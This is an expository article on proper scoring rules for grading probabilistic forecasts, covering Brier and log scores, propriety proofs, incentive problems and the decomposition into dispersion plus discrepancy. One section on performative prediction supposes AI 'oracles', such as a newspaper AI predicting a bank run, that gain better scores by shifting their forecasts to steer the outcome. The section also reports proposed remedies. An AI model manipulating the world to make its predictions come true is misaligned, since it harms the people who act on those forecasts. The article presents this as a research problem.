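# Proper Scoring Rules and Discrepancy Functions for Evaluating Probabilistic Models

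## How is a prediction made of probabilities graded?

Many models output probabilities instead of a single answer. A weather service gives a 70 percent chance of rain, or a medical classifier puts 0.9 on one diagnosis and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the others. A scoring rule is a formula that grades such a prediction by taking the stated probabilities and the actual outcome and returning a number. The rule is called proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities of the outcomes. Proper scoring rules began in meteorology. Economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them to fit and compare models.

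### The forecast and the outcomes that test it

The predictive distribution, q, is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes. The outcome that occurs is y, and q(y) is the probability the model gave it. A yes-or-no event needs only one number, the probability of "yes", because the two probabilities sum to 1. For these events, q also stands for that number, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

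The outcomes used to grade a prediction come from the reference distribution, p. In machine learning, the usual source is a test set, which consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. A simulator can also supply outcomes, and anyone can rerun it from the same starting point to see many draws from p, where the world would give only one. With human annotators, p is the spread of labels that people give to the same item. If seven in ten readers think a comment is sarcastic, p assigns 0.7 to "sarcastic". Future events are the hardest case, since an election happens only once and the evaluator has to wait for it.

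*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) gives a computer program, a human expert and a physical sensor as examples of what a reference distribution can represent, and warns that the reference may be imperfect. If a rain gauge is faulty, a forecast that scores well against it agrees with the gauge's readings but may not match the actual rainfall.

A model's grade also depends on whether the model was fitted to the outcomes used to grade it. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, simulated 20 data points from a known model, fitted a second model of the same form to them, and graded both with a penalty based on the predicted mean and variance. On those 20 points, the fitted model had a lower average penalty than the true model (0.943 against 1.002) because it had adapted to chance variation in the small sample. On 2,000 new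 points, which covered a wider range of inputs, the true model had the lower average penalty (1.082 against 1.510).

The most familiar grade is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's most probable answer is right. Accuracy ignores how high that answer's probability was, so a 0.51 chance of rain and a 0.99 chance both count as "rain", although the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to move a wedding indoors. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten, and one forecasting service gives a 0.7 chance of rain every day while another gives 1. Both have an accuracy of 70 percent, even though the second gave rain a probability of 1 on three days that stayed dry.

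### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule keeps the probabilities. It is a function S(q,y) that assigns a penalty to the predictive distribution q when y occurs, and a lower penalty is better. One outcome says little about a forecast of 0.7, since such a forecast allows for either result, so the theory works with averages. The expected score S(q;p) is the average penalty of q when the outcomes follow p:

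S(q;p) = Σ p(y) S(q,y), summed over all possible outcomes y.

(For a continuous quantity an integral replaces the sum.) The rule is proper if, for every choice of p and q,

S(p;p) ≤ S(q;p).

In words, no report has a lower expected penalty than the distribution the outcomes follow, whatever that distribution is. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse, so that equality holds only when q = p. Border's lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* (2019) point out that a constant score, which gives everybody the same grade whatever happens, is proper. Strictness matters because such a score would be useless for telling forecasts apart.

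In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators average the penalties over the cases they have, (1/n) Σ S(qᵢ,yᵢ), and prefer the model with the lower average. The cases need not be alike. Lindgren shows that the average of a proper score is still proper when the forecast and the distribution of outcomes change from day to day.

The literature reads p in this definition in two ways. In the game described by Dawid and Musio (2014) in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, a forecaster announces a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty. Here p is the forecaster's private belief, and propriety means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, object to calling this p the "true" probability, because another forecaster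 may hold a different one about the same event. In model evaluation, p is the distribution that generates the test outcomes. The inequality is the same under both readings, but in model evaluation it describes which predictive distribution receives the lowest penalty on average, rather than a person's incentives.

Other conventions appear in the original papers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward for the forecaster to maximise, which reverses the inequality. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find that most of the more recent literature treats it as a penalty, and remark that "loss function" would have been the better name. Dawid and Musio put the outcome first, as S(x,Q), and call the forecast Q, while Waghmare and Ziegel call it P. It helps to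 check which argument is the forecast before copying a formula.

Two scoring rules come up constantly. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared error of the stated probability:

S(q,y) = (q − y)².

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

S(q,y) = −ln q(y),

which is −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both are strictly proper. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, whereas the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0.99 to an event that fails to happen pays 0.98 under the first and about 4.6 under the second.

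### An event with probability 0.7

A more obvious penalty than either formula is 1 − q(y), the total probability that the forecast gave to outcomes that didn't happen. Someone who gave 0.8 to what happened gets a penalty of 0.2, and someone who gave it 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.7.

Now suppose that the event has probability 0.7. With probability 0.7 it happens and the penalty is 1 − q; with probability 0.3 it does not, and the penalty is q. The expected penalty is therefore

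0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The expected penalty falls steadily as q rises, so the best report is q = 1. A forecaster who knows that the chance is 0.7 can therefore reduce the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by exaggerating and claiming certainty. The table gives the expected penalties of five reports under this linear penalty, the two proper scores, and the plain error rate, which gives a penalty of 1 whenever the answer with the higher reported probability is wrong.

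| Reported probability q | Linear penalty | Brier score | Log score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.795 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores are both lowest on average when the forecaster reports 0.7, the event's true probability. Under the Brier score, a report of 1 does as badly on average as a report of 0.4, which wrongly implies that the event is less likely than not. Under the log score, a report of 1 has an infinite average score, because three times in ten the forecaster has given probability zero to what happened. The error rate is proper because no report beats 0.7, but every report above one half ties with it, which is the same problem that accuracy has.

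Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the linear penalty favours an extreme report for every belief except one half, not just for 0.7. The best report is 1 if the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not, and 0 if the forecaster thinks it is less likely. At exactly one half, all reports have the same expected penalty. They call any report that differs from the forecaster's belief "hedging". In everyday English, hedging means moving towards the middle, but under the linear penalty the forecaster hedges by feigning certainty.

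For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score equals the linear penalty minus q(1 − q), whichever way the event turns out. Squaring therefore reduces the penalty for uncertain predictions, by 0.25 at q = 0.5, by 0.21 at q = 0.7 and by nothing at q = 0 or 1. In the example, moving from 0.7 to 1 lowers the expected linear penalty by 0.12 but loses the reduction of 0.21. The course notes *Scoring Rules* describe the same correction as a quadratic punishment added to a naive linear reward, so that forecasters no longer gain by pushing a prediction to 0 or 1. A short proof shows that the reduction is exactly the right size for every p, not only the one in the example.

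Lindgren describes an early attempt to improve on squared error for numerical predictions, which added the predicted variance to the squared error of the predicted mean to penalize vague predictions. The sum resembles the textbook formula of squared bias plus variance, but it rewards models for understating their uncertainty. Its expected value is the variance of the outcomes, plus the squared error in the mean, plus the variance that the model states. A model can bring that last term to zero by stating no uncertainty. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, a forecast with the right mean and the right spread has an expected penalty of 200, while one with the right mean and no spread has an expected penalty of 100.

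The first published example of the score, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), used real weather. Rain followed three of the ten probability forecasts, and the score was 0.19. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result of the one-number formula, so the score is 0.095 on the scale used here. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than to state 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.21. Stating 0.2 every time, as past climate records might suggest, gives 0.22. Predicting "no rain" with certainty on all ten days gives 0.30, even though that prediction is right seven times out of ten.

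Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The forecaster who always gives 0.3 is perfectly calibrated on those ten days but not at all sharp. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, the forecasts that gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more were sharp but poorly calibrated, because it rained on only half of those occasions.

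### Origins

Forecasters were using probabilities before there was a good way to grade them. W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, as Border recounts, and E. B. Garriott in the United States objected that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms." Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, was concerned that forecasters focused on the verification score rather than the weather and ended up "playing the system". His 1950 paper proposed the squared-error score as a solution, though Border finds its argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving in 1952 that the log score is strictly proper. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy stated which scoring rules are proper in general, without giving a proof. In a 1981 letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy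 recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. He also recalled that a colleague had found an error in the case of just two kinds of weather, but that he had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was at issue. The word "proper" apparently came from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery, who trace the idea itself back to Good. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made such scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and the general description of proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes is now named after McCarthy and Savage.

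## Why does a proper scoring rule reward reporting the true distribution?

For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra answer the question. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

S(q;p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

Completing the square turns this into

S(q;p) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

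The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The squared term is zero when q = p and positive for every other report, which makes the score strictly proper. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, the honest forecaster's 0.21 is p(1 − p), and a report of 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04. With more than two outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, and the same argument applies to each outcome.

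The log score needs a different argument. Reporting q when the outcomes follow p raises the expected penalty by

S(q;p) − S(p;p) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

a quantity known as the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see that it is never negative, start from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over the outcomes that p allows gives

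Σ p(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − p(y)] ≤ 0,

because over those outcomes the p(y) sum to 1 and the q(y) to at most 1. Flipping the sign gives the result. Equality holds only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper too.

### The curve behind every proper score

These two proofs look unrelated, but a single picture covers both, along with every other proper score for a yes-or-no event. Put the event's probability p on the horizontal axis and the expected penalty on the vertical axis. For a fixed report q, the expected penalty is

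S(q;p) = p S(q,1) + (1 − p) S(q,0),

which is a straight line in p. Its height at the right-hand edge, where p = 1, is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the penalty if it does not. Every possible report has a line of this kind.

If the score is proper, then at each point p, no line is lower than the line for the honest report, q = p. The generalised entropy H(p), the lowest attainable expected penalty, is therefore the lower edge of the set of lines. The line for report q is tangent to this edge because it touches the edge at p = q and never goes below it. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, meaning that it lies on or above any chord between two of its points.

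The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave curve H, draw its tangent at q, and read off the height of the tangent at 1 and at 0:

S(q,1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q,0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

With H(q) = q(1 − q), the slope is H′(q) = 1 − 2q. The tangent at q then has height q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)² at 1 and q(1 − q) − q(1 − 2q) = q² at 0. These are the two Brier penalties. At q = 0.7, the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent's height is 0.09 at 1 and 0.49 at 0. If H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) instead, the tangent's heights are −ln q at 1 and −ln(1 − q) at 0, which give the log score. The log score has no upper limit because this curve becomes vertical at its two ends.

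The discrepancy d(q,p) is the extra expected penalty for reporting q when the true distribution is p. It equals the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q.

The picture also shows why the linear penalty, 1 − q(y), rewards exaggeration. Its lines all pass through the point where p and the expected penalty are both one half, and their lower edge is a tent whose height is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Only the lines for q = 0 and q = 1 run along the sides of the tent. The others touch it only at the peak, so unless p is one half, the expected penalty is lowest for a report of 0 or 1. The error rate has the same lower edge, but every report above one half has the same line, along the right-hand side, so those reports tie. A strictly proper score needs a lower edge that is strictly concave, with no straight stretches.

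At the peak of the tent, many different lines touch the curve without cutting below it, so the general theorem uses "supergradients" instead of slopes. A supergradient of H at q is a function h_q(y) of the outcome that satisfies

H(q) + E_p[h_q] − E_q[h_q] ≥ H(p) for every p,

where E_p is the average over outcomes drawn from p. It describes a flat surface that touches H at q and lies on or above it everywhere else. The theorem, which Gneiting and Raftery proved for outcomes of any kind, is that a regular scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a concave function H such that

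S(q,y) = H(q) + h_q(y) − E_q[h_q].

Regularity is a mild condition. In Waghmare and Ziegel's version, an honest forecaster's expected penalty must be finite, and no other report may have an expected penalty of minus infinity. Dishonest reports may have infinite positive penalties, so the log score qualifies.

To prove this, first suppose S has the stated form. Averaging S(q,y) over outcomes y drawn from p gives the left-hand side of the supergradient inequality, which is at least H(p). Setting q = p shows that H(p) is the expected penalty for reporting p when p is the true distribution, so S is proper. Conversely, suppose S is proper and define H(p) as S(p;p). Then H(p) is the minimum over q of the expected penalties S(q;p). Each of these is linear in p, so H is concave, and S(q,y) serves as the supergradient h_q(y).

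Hendrickson and Buehler gave the formal proof missing from McCarthy's 1956 statement in 1971, according to *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012). Gneiting and Raftery mention that Savage called his own version, also from 1971, "figurative". H determines the score completely if the curve is smooth and the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Ovcharov, 2018) shows that at the boundary of the set of distributions, either no supergradient exists or there are infinitely many. For continuous outcomes, the boundary can be the entire set. Ovcharov recovers a unique score for several standard entropies, including the one behind the log score, by restricting which functions count as supergradients.

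Concavity means that, under a proper score, extra information never raises the expected penalty of a forecaster who uses it honestly. For example, suppose a forecaster can only say 0.5, but a colleague with better instruments knows each day whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.9. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25, and the colleague's is 0.09.

### Prizes and payments

The theorem describes average penalties. To conclude that a forecaster will be honest, we must also assume that the forecaster is trying to minimise the expected penalty, that the payoff is a linear function of the score, and that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

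In a contest, the forecaster with the lowest expected penalty is not necessarily the most likely to win. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories, and that most forecasters compete for prizes that go only to the top of the ranking. Suppose forecasters are ranked by Brier score on a single yes-or-no event. The highest report wins if the event happens and the lowest wins if it does not, so a forecaster whose report lies between two others is certain to lose. If there is only one rival, who honestly reports 0.7, a forecaster who also believes 0.7 would tie by saying so. Reporting 0.71 would win outright with probability 0.7 and raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Winner-take-all prizes therefore encourage forecasters to take big risks, and the paper reports that such misreporting also occurs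 in real competitions.

A payoff can also be a nonlinear function of the score. Meteorologists often use a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average penalty to that of a reference forecast, typically one based on past climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In an extreme case, the forecaster is scored on a single event and the reference forecast is 0.3. The reference penalty is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, so the same forecaster penalty lowers the skill score far more if the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected skill score of about −0.76 when reporting 0.7, but can raise it to its maximum of zero by reporting 0.3. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible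 as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Money raises a similar problem, since most people would rather have a sure 50 dollars than an even chance of 100. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that for yes-or-no events such risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards one half, and shade them more the more risk-averse they are. In one case the size of the effect has a simple formula. Suppose the forecaster receives a + b ln q(y) and values an amount of money x at −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. The best report then satisfies

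reported odds = (true odds)^(1/(1 + αb)).

If αb = 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) reports 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Cutting the payments to a tenth raises the report to about 0.88, but it also gives the forecaster less reason to work carefully. Whether smaller payments help depends on the shape of the utility function. For some standard shapes, scaling the payments has no effect on the report.

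With more than two outcomes, risk aversion compresses the ratios between the reported probabilities, but it can push an individual probability past the equal share. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster who believes (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) reports about 0.35 for the first outcome, which is above one third. Someone who takes such reports at face value may reject the better of two projects even when the forecaster's true beliefs favour it in every respect.

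If the utility function is known and invertible, applying its inverse to the score before paying makes honesty optimal again, as Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) note in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*. When attitudes to risk are unknown, Sandroni and Shmaya recommend offering two prizes and making the larger one more likely the better the score. With the Brier score, its probability could be 1 − (q − y)². Expected utility is linear in probabilities whatever the person's utility for money, so honesty is again optimal. Some people don't maximize expected utility, and for them Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed and experimentally tested a correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*.

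### Forecasts that change what they predict

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Most later work relies on the same assumption without stating it. The assumption fails for a published forecast of heavy traffic, which sends drivers onto other roads, and for many economic forecasts. Predictions that influence the event are called "performative". In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) used a model of yes-or-no forecasts to show that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world.

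*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed analysis of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. It was motivated by a proposal in AI safety to build "oracles", systems that only make predictions and pursue no goals of their own. If f(q) is the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced q, then an honest report is a fixed point, a value with f(q) = q, so the announcement is still right after people have reacted to it.

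The tangent picture explains why a proper score fails to pick out the fixed point. Holding the event's probability fixed, a small misstatement near an honest report barely raises the expected penalty, because the penalty is flat at its minimum. But the misstatement also shifts the event's probability at the rate f′(q), and each unit of that shift changes the expected penalty by the slope of the tangent, H′(q). Unless f′(q) or H′(q) is zero, the forecaster gains by shifting the report slightly in the direction that makes the event easier to predict. Suppose f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q. The only honest report is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. Announcing 0.9 raises the event's probability to 0.82, so the report is off by 0.08, yet the expected score falls to 0.154.

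Stronger influence can have worse effects. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.09. Reporting that a run is certain makes its probability 0.946 and gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.054.

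Choosing another score does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are cases with weak influence and a single fixed point in which the best report is not the fixed point. If the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For yes-or-no events, if there is a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast, one can design a score that keeps the error as small as one likes. But as the permitted error shrinks, the score must make accuracy at some probabilities matter exponentially more than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can reduce the error below a certain bound, which for weak influence grows in proportion to the strength of the influence. In simulations with five outcomes,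 linear responses and the Brier score, the average Euclidean distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.10.

One remedy is for the forecaster to improve the report while treating the distribution of outcomes as fixed, then let the outcomes respond to the new report, and repeat. If the process settles, it settles on an honest report. When there are several honest reports, the starting point determines which one the process reaches, and it may not be the one people would want.

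Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues use the example of an epidemic in which a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them. In the simplest version, no single number can be right, but the pair "many infections without distancing, few with it" can be, because it covers both reactions. Even so, proper scores do not guarantee honest conditional forecasts. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the better action a 0.2 chance and forecasts the worse one correctly gets a lower, and therefore better, expected score of about 0.19. The decision-maker then takes the worse action, so the false forecast is never tested. Boeken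 and colleagues prove that no ordinary score, apart from trivial ones such as a constant, stays proper across all the ways in which forecasts might affect the choice.

They propose two ways to address the forecaster's incentive to make the world more predictable. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small proper score. The other is to collect several outcomes after the same forecast, estimate H from them and subtract it, so the forecaster no longer gains from making the world more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition for the same purpose. If two predictors each receive the other's penalty minus their own, an easier question helps both equally and gives neither an advantage. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that under zero-sum competition predictors have no incentive to influence which action the decision-maker takes, and that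 only zero-sum competition achieves this. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes, even where steering would otherwise have improved their scores. Unlike a winner-take-all prize, the reward depends on the margin between the two scores, so exaggerating to overtake a rival brings no extra reward.

### Honest reports and accurate ones

Even when every assumption holds, propriety only makes reporting one's belief the best strategy given that belief. It doesn't ensure that the belief matches the true distribution. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.3 when it actually has probability 0.7. The forecaster reports 0.3 and expects a Brier score of 0.21, but the true expected score is 0.4² + 0.21 = 0.37. Reporting 0.5 would have been dishonest but would have lowered the expected score to 0.25, which the forecaster had no way of knowing.

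Only outcomes can show how far a forecast is from the distribution that generates them. A score can give people a reason to improve their beliefs, since better information lowers the expected penalty. For example, a forecaster who learns each day whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.9, instead of always saying 0.5, lowers their expected Brier score by 0.16, but they will make the effort only if the stakes are high enough for that reduction to justify it.

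## How does a scoring rule measure the gap between a model and a reference distribution?

An expected score depends on both how wrong a forecast is and how unpredictable the outcomes are. A forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and so does a forecast of 0.9 for an event with probability 0.7. The discrepancy subtracts the expected score that a forecast of the true probability would get, so it is 0 for the coin and 0.04 for the other event.

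Philip Dawid showed how to derive the score, the generalised entropy and the discrepancy from a decision problem and its loss function. The derivation appears in a technical report that later papers cite as 1998, although Dawid's own list of reports dates it to 1994.

### From a decision to a discrepancy

Suppose someone decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Taking it incurs a loss of 1, whatever the weather, and getting wet incurs a loss of 4. The chance of rain is 0.3, but the person knows only a model's prediction.

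A decision problem of this kind consists of a set of possible actions and a loss L(a,y) for choosing action a when the outcome is y. The Bayes act under a predictive distribution q, written a_q, is the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated as if q were correct. If the model gives rain a probability of q, going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 4q and taking it has a loss of 1, so the Bayes act is to take the umbrella whenever q is above 0.25. If two actions tie, any fixed rule for choosing between them will do. The choice can change the score for a particular outcome, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) points out, but the score stays proper.

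The model's score is the loss that this action turns out to bring:

S(q,y) = L(a_q,y).

A model that assigns rain a probability above 0.25 gets a penalty of 1 whatever the weather. A model that assigns it a lower probability gets a penalty of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Such a score is always proper. When the outcomes follow p, the expected score of q is the expected loss of a_q. By definition, no action has a lower expected loss under p than a_p, so no model has a lower expected score than p.

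The generalised entropy is this lowest expected loss,

H(p) = E_p[L(a_p,y)],

and the discrepancy is the extra loss from acting on q when the outcomes follow p:

d(q,p) = E_p[L(a_q,y) − L(a_p,y)].

With a 0.3 chance of rain, the expected loss is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 without the umbrella and 1 with it, so H(p) = 1. Someone who relies on a model with a rain probability of 0.2 will go without the umbrella, so that model has a discrepancy of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If the model's rain probability is 0.9, they will take the umbrella, which is the right decision, so the discrepancy is zero.

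Yet 0.9 is three times the true chance, while 0.2 is close to it. The two models' Brier discrepancies are 0.36 and 0.01. A badly wrong model can have zero discrepancy here because the umbrella score is proper but not strictly proper. All reports above 0.25 lead to the same action and so to the same penalties. The entropy curve H(p) therefore rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 0.25, then stays at 1. A zero discrepancy shows only that the model's error does no harm in this decision at these prices. If the umbrella cost 2, the threshold would move to 0.5, and the 0.9 model would have a discrepancy of 0.8 while the 0.2 model would have none.

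The generalised entropy also gives the value of extra information. Suppose a radar reading changes the chance of rain to 0.1 on three mornings out of four and to 0.9 on the other, so the average is still 0.3. The person leaves the umbrella at home on the 0.1 mornings, at an expected loss of 0.4, and takes it on the 0.9 mornings, at a loss of 1. The average expected loss falls from 1 to 0.55, so the reading is worth up to 0.45 a day. Dawid and Musio call this reduction the "dependence" of the outcome on the reading. Under the log score it equals the mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

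### Turning losses into proper scores

Every proper score arises from a decision in this way, for a reason that *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) calls "somewhat trivial". The possible actions are the distributions that one could report, and the loss is the score. Because the score is proper, reporting q is a Bayes act under q, so the construction gives back the same score. The Brier and log scores are therefore losses for the decision of which distribution to report. Researchers also use the construction to design new measures. *ECUASₙ* (2026), for example, derives proper scores from a cost function for decisions, to evaluate systems that report uncertainty along with their answers.

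The same method can repair an improper score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, treat the improper score as a loss, find the report that minimises it for each possible belief, and give the forecaster the penalty for that report. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, because the repaired score already uses the best report for the stated belief. With the linear penalty 1 − q(y), the best report is 0 or 1, so the repaired score is the error rate. The sum of squared error and predicted variance is lowest when the forecaster reports zero variance, so its repaired version is squared error.

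Neither of these repaired scores is strictly proper. Some scores cannot be repaired because no best report exists. For example, if the penalty is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, a forecaster can always lower it by stating a larger variance. Brehmer and Gneiting show that capping the variance would solve this, but every forecaster would then do best to state the cap, and the score would again amount to squared error.

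### Dispersion plus discrepancy

Rearranging the definition of the discrepancy gives

S(q;p) = H(p) + d(q,p),

or, in words, expected score = dispersion of the reference + discrepancy. The entropy measures dispersion in the sense that it is the loss that remains even for someone who knows p. If the outcome were certain, one could choose the ideal action for it, and the more the outcomes vary, the less well any single action can suit them all. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) accordingly treats H as a generalised spread, and Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, note that DeGroot had proposed concave functions as general measures of uncertainty in 1962.

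*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the identity to distinguish three quantities that machine-learning researchers often conflate. The expected score measures predictive performance, H(p) measures how dispersed the evaluation data are, and the discrepancy measures how much worse it is to act on the model than on the reference distribution. All three require outcomes from p, but computing the model's own uncertainty, H(q), does not.

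Several familiar formulas turn out to be special cases. Suppose the action is to name a single number a, and the loss is (a − y)². Writing μ_p for the mean of p, and expanding the square around it, gives

E_p[(a − y)²] = (a − μ_p)² + Var_p(y),

because the cross term averages to zero. The best number to name under p is therefore the mean μ_p, and under q it is μ_q. The entropy is the variance of the outcomes and the discrepancy is (μ_q − μ_p)². The identity becomes the textbook rule that mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias. Like the umbrella score, this score is not strictly proper. If the temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 40 degrees, a model that predicts exactly 20 degrees with certainty has zero discrepancy.

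For the log score, the action is to report a distribution. The expected score is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) ln q(y), which many machine-learning systems minimise in training. The dispersion is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p(y) ln p(y), and the discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference to the model. The Brier score of a yes-or-no event has a dispersion of p(1 − p) and a discrepancy of (q − p)², as completing the square showed. With more than two outcomes, the sum of squared errors has a dispersion of 1 − Σ p(y)² and a discrepancy of Σ [q(y) − p(y)]², the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

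For the error rate, the dispersion is 1 − max p(y), which is the error rate of always predicting the most probable outcome under p. The discrepancy is max p(y) minus the probability, under p, of the model's top answer.

The table applies the identity to an event with probability 0.7 and two models, which give it 0.6 and 0.9.

| Score and model | Expected score | Dispersion | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
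| Brier, q = 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Brier, q = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Log, q = 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.022 |
| Log, q = 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

(One of the log rows doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Most of each expected score is dispersion, which hides how different the models are. The 0.9 model's expected Brier score is only about 14 percent higher than the 0.6 model's, but its discrepancy is four times as large under the Brier score and about seven times as large under the log score.

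Ranking models on the same outcomes doesn't require knowing the dispersion. It adds the same amount to every model's expected score, so the difference between two expected scores equals the difference between the discrepancies (0.03 for the Brier scores in the table). Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) make this point in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, but see a reason to prefer the discrepancy, since its ideal value is zero. The dispersion matters when measuring how much a model could improve, or when comparing models evaluated on different sets of outcomes. It is harder to estimate than the expected score, because a single outcome for each case doesn't show how much the outcomes could have varied.

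The size of H(p) is also partly a matter of convention. Adding any function of the outcome alone to a score changes the expected score and the entropy by the same amount, so the discrepancy stays the same (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012, *Proper Local Scoring Rules*). Changing units has this effect on the log score. Stating a length in centimetres instead of metres divides the probability density by 100, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to both the expected score and the entropy. The entropy of a continuous quantity can even be negative, and is about −0.88 for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. A log score for a continuous quantity is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how good the model is, whereas the discrepancy is the same in any units.

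### Averaging over inputs, and imperfect references

Most models make a different prediction for each input, such as a patient's test results or today's air pressure. Each input therefore has its own predictive distribution, reference distribution, and discrepancy between the two. *Models as Approximations* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) averages this discrepancy over the distribution of the inputs.

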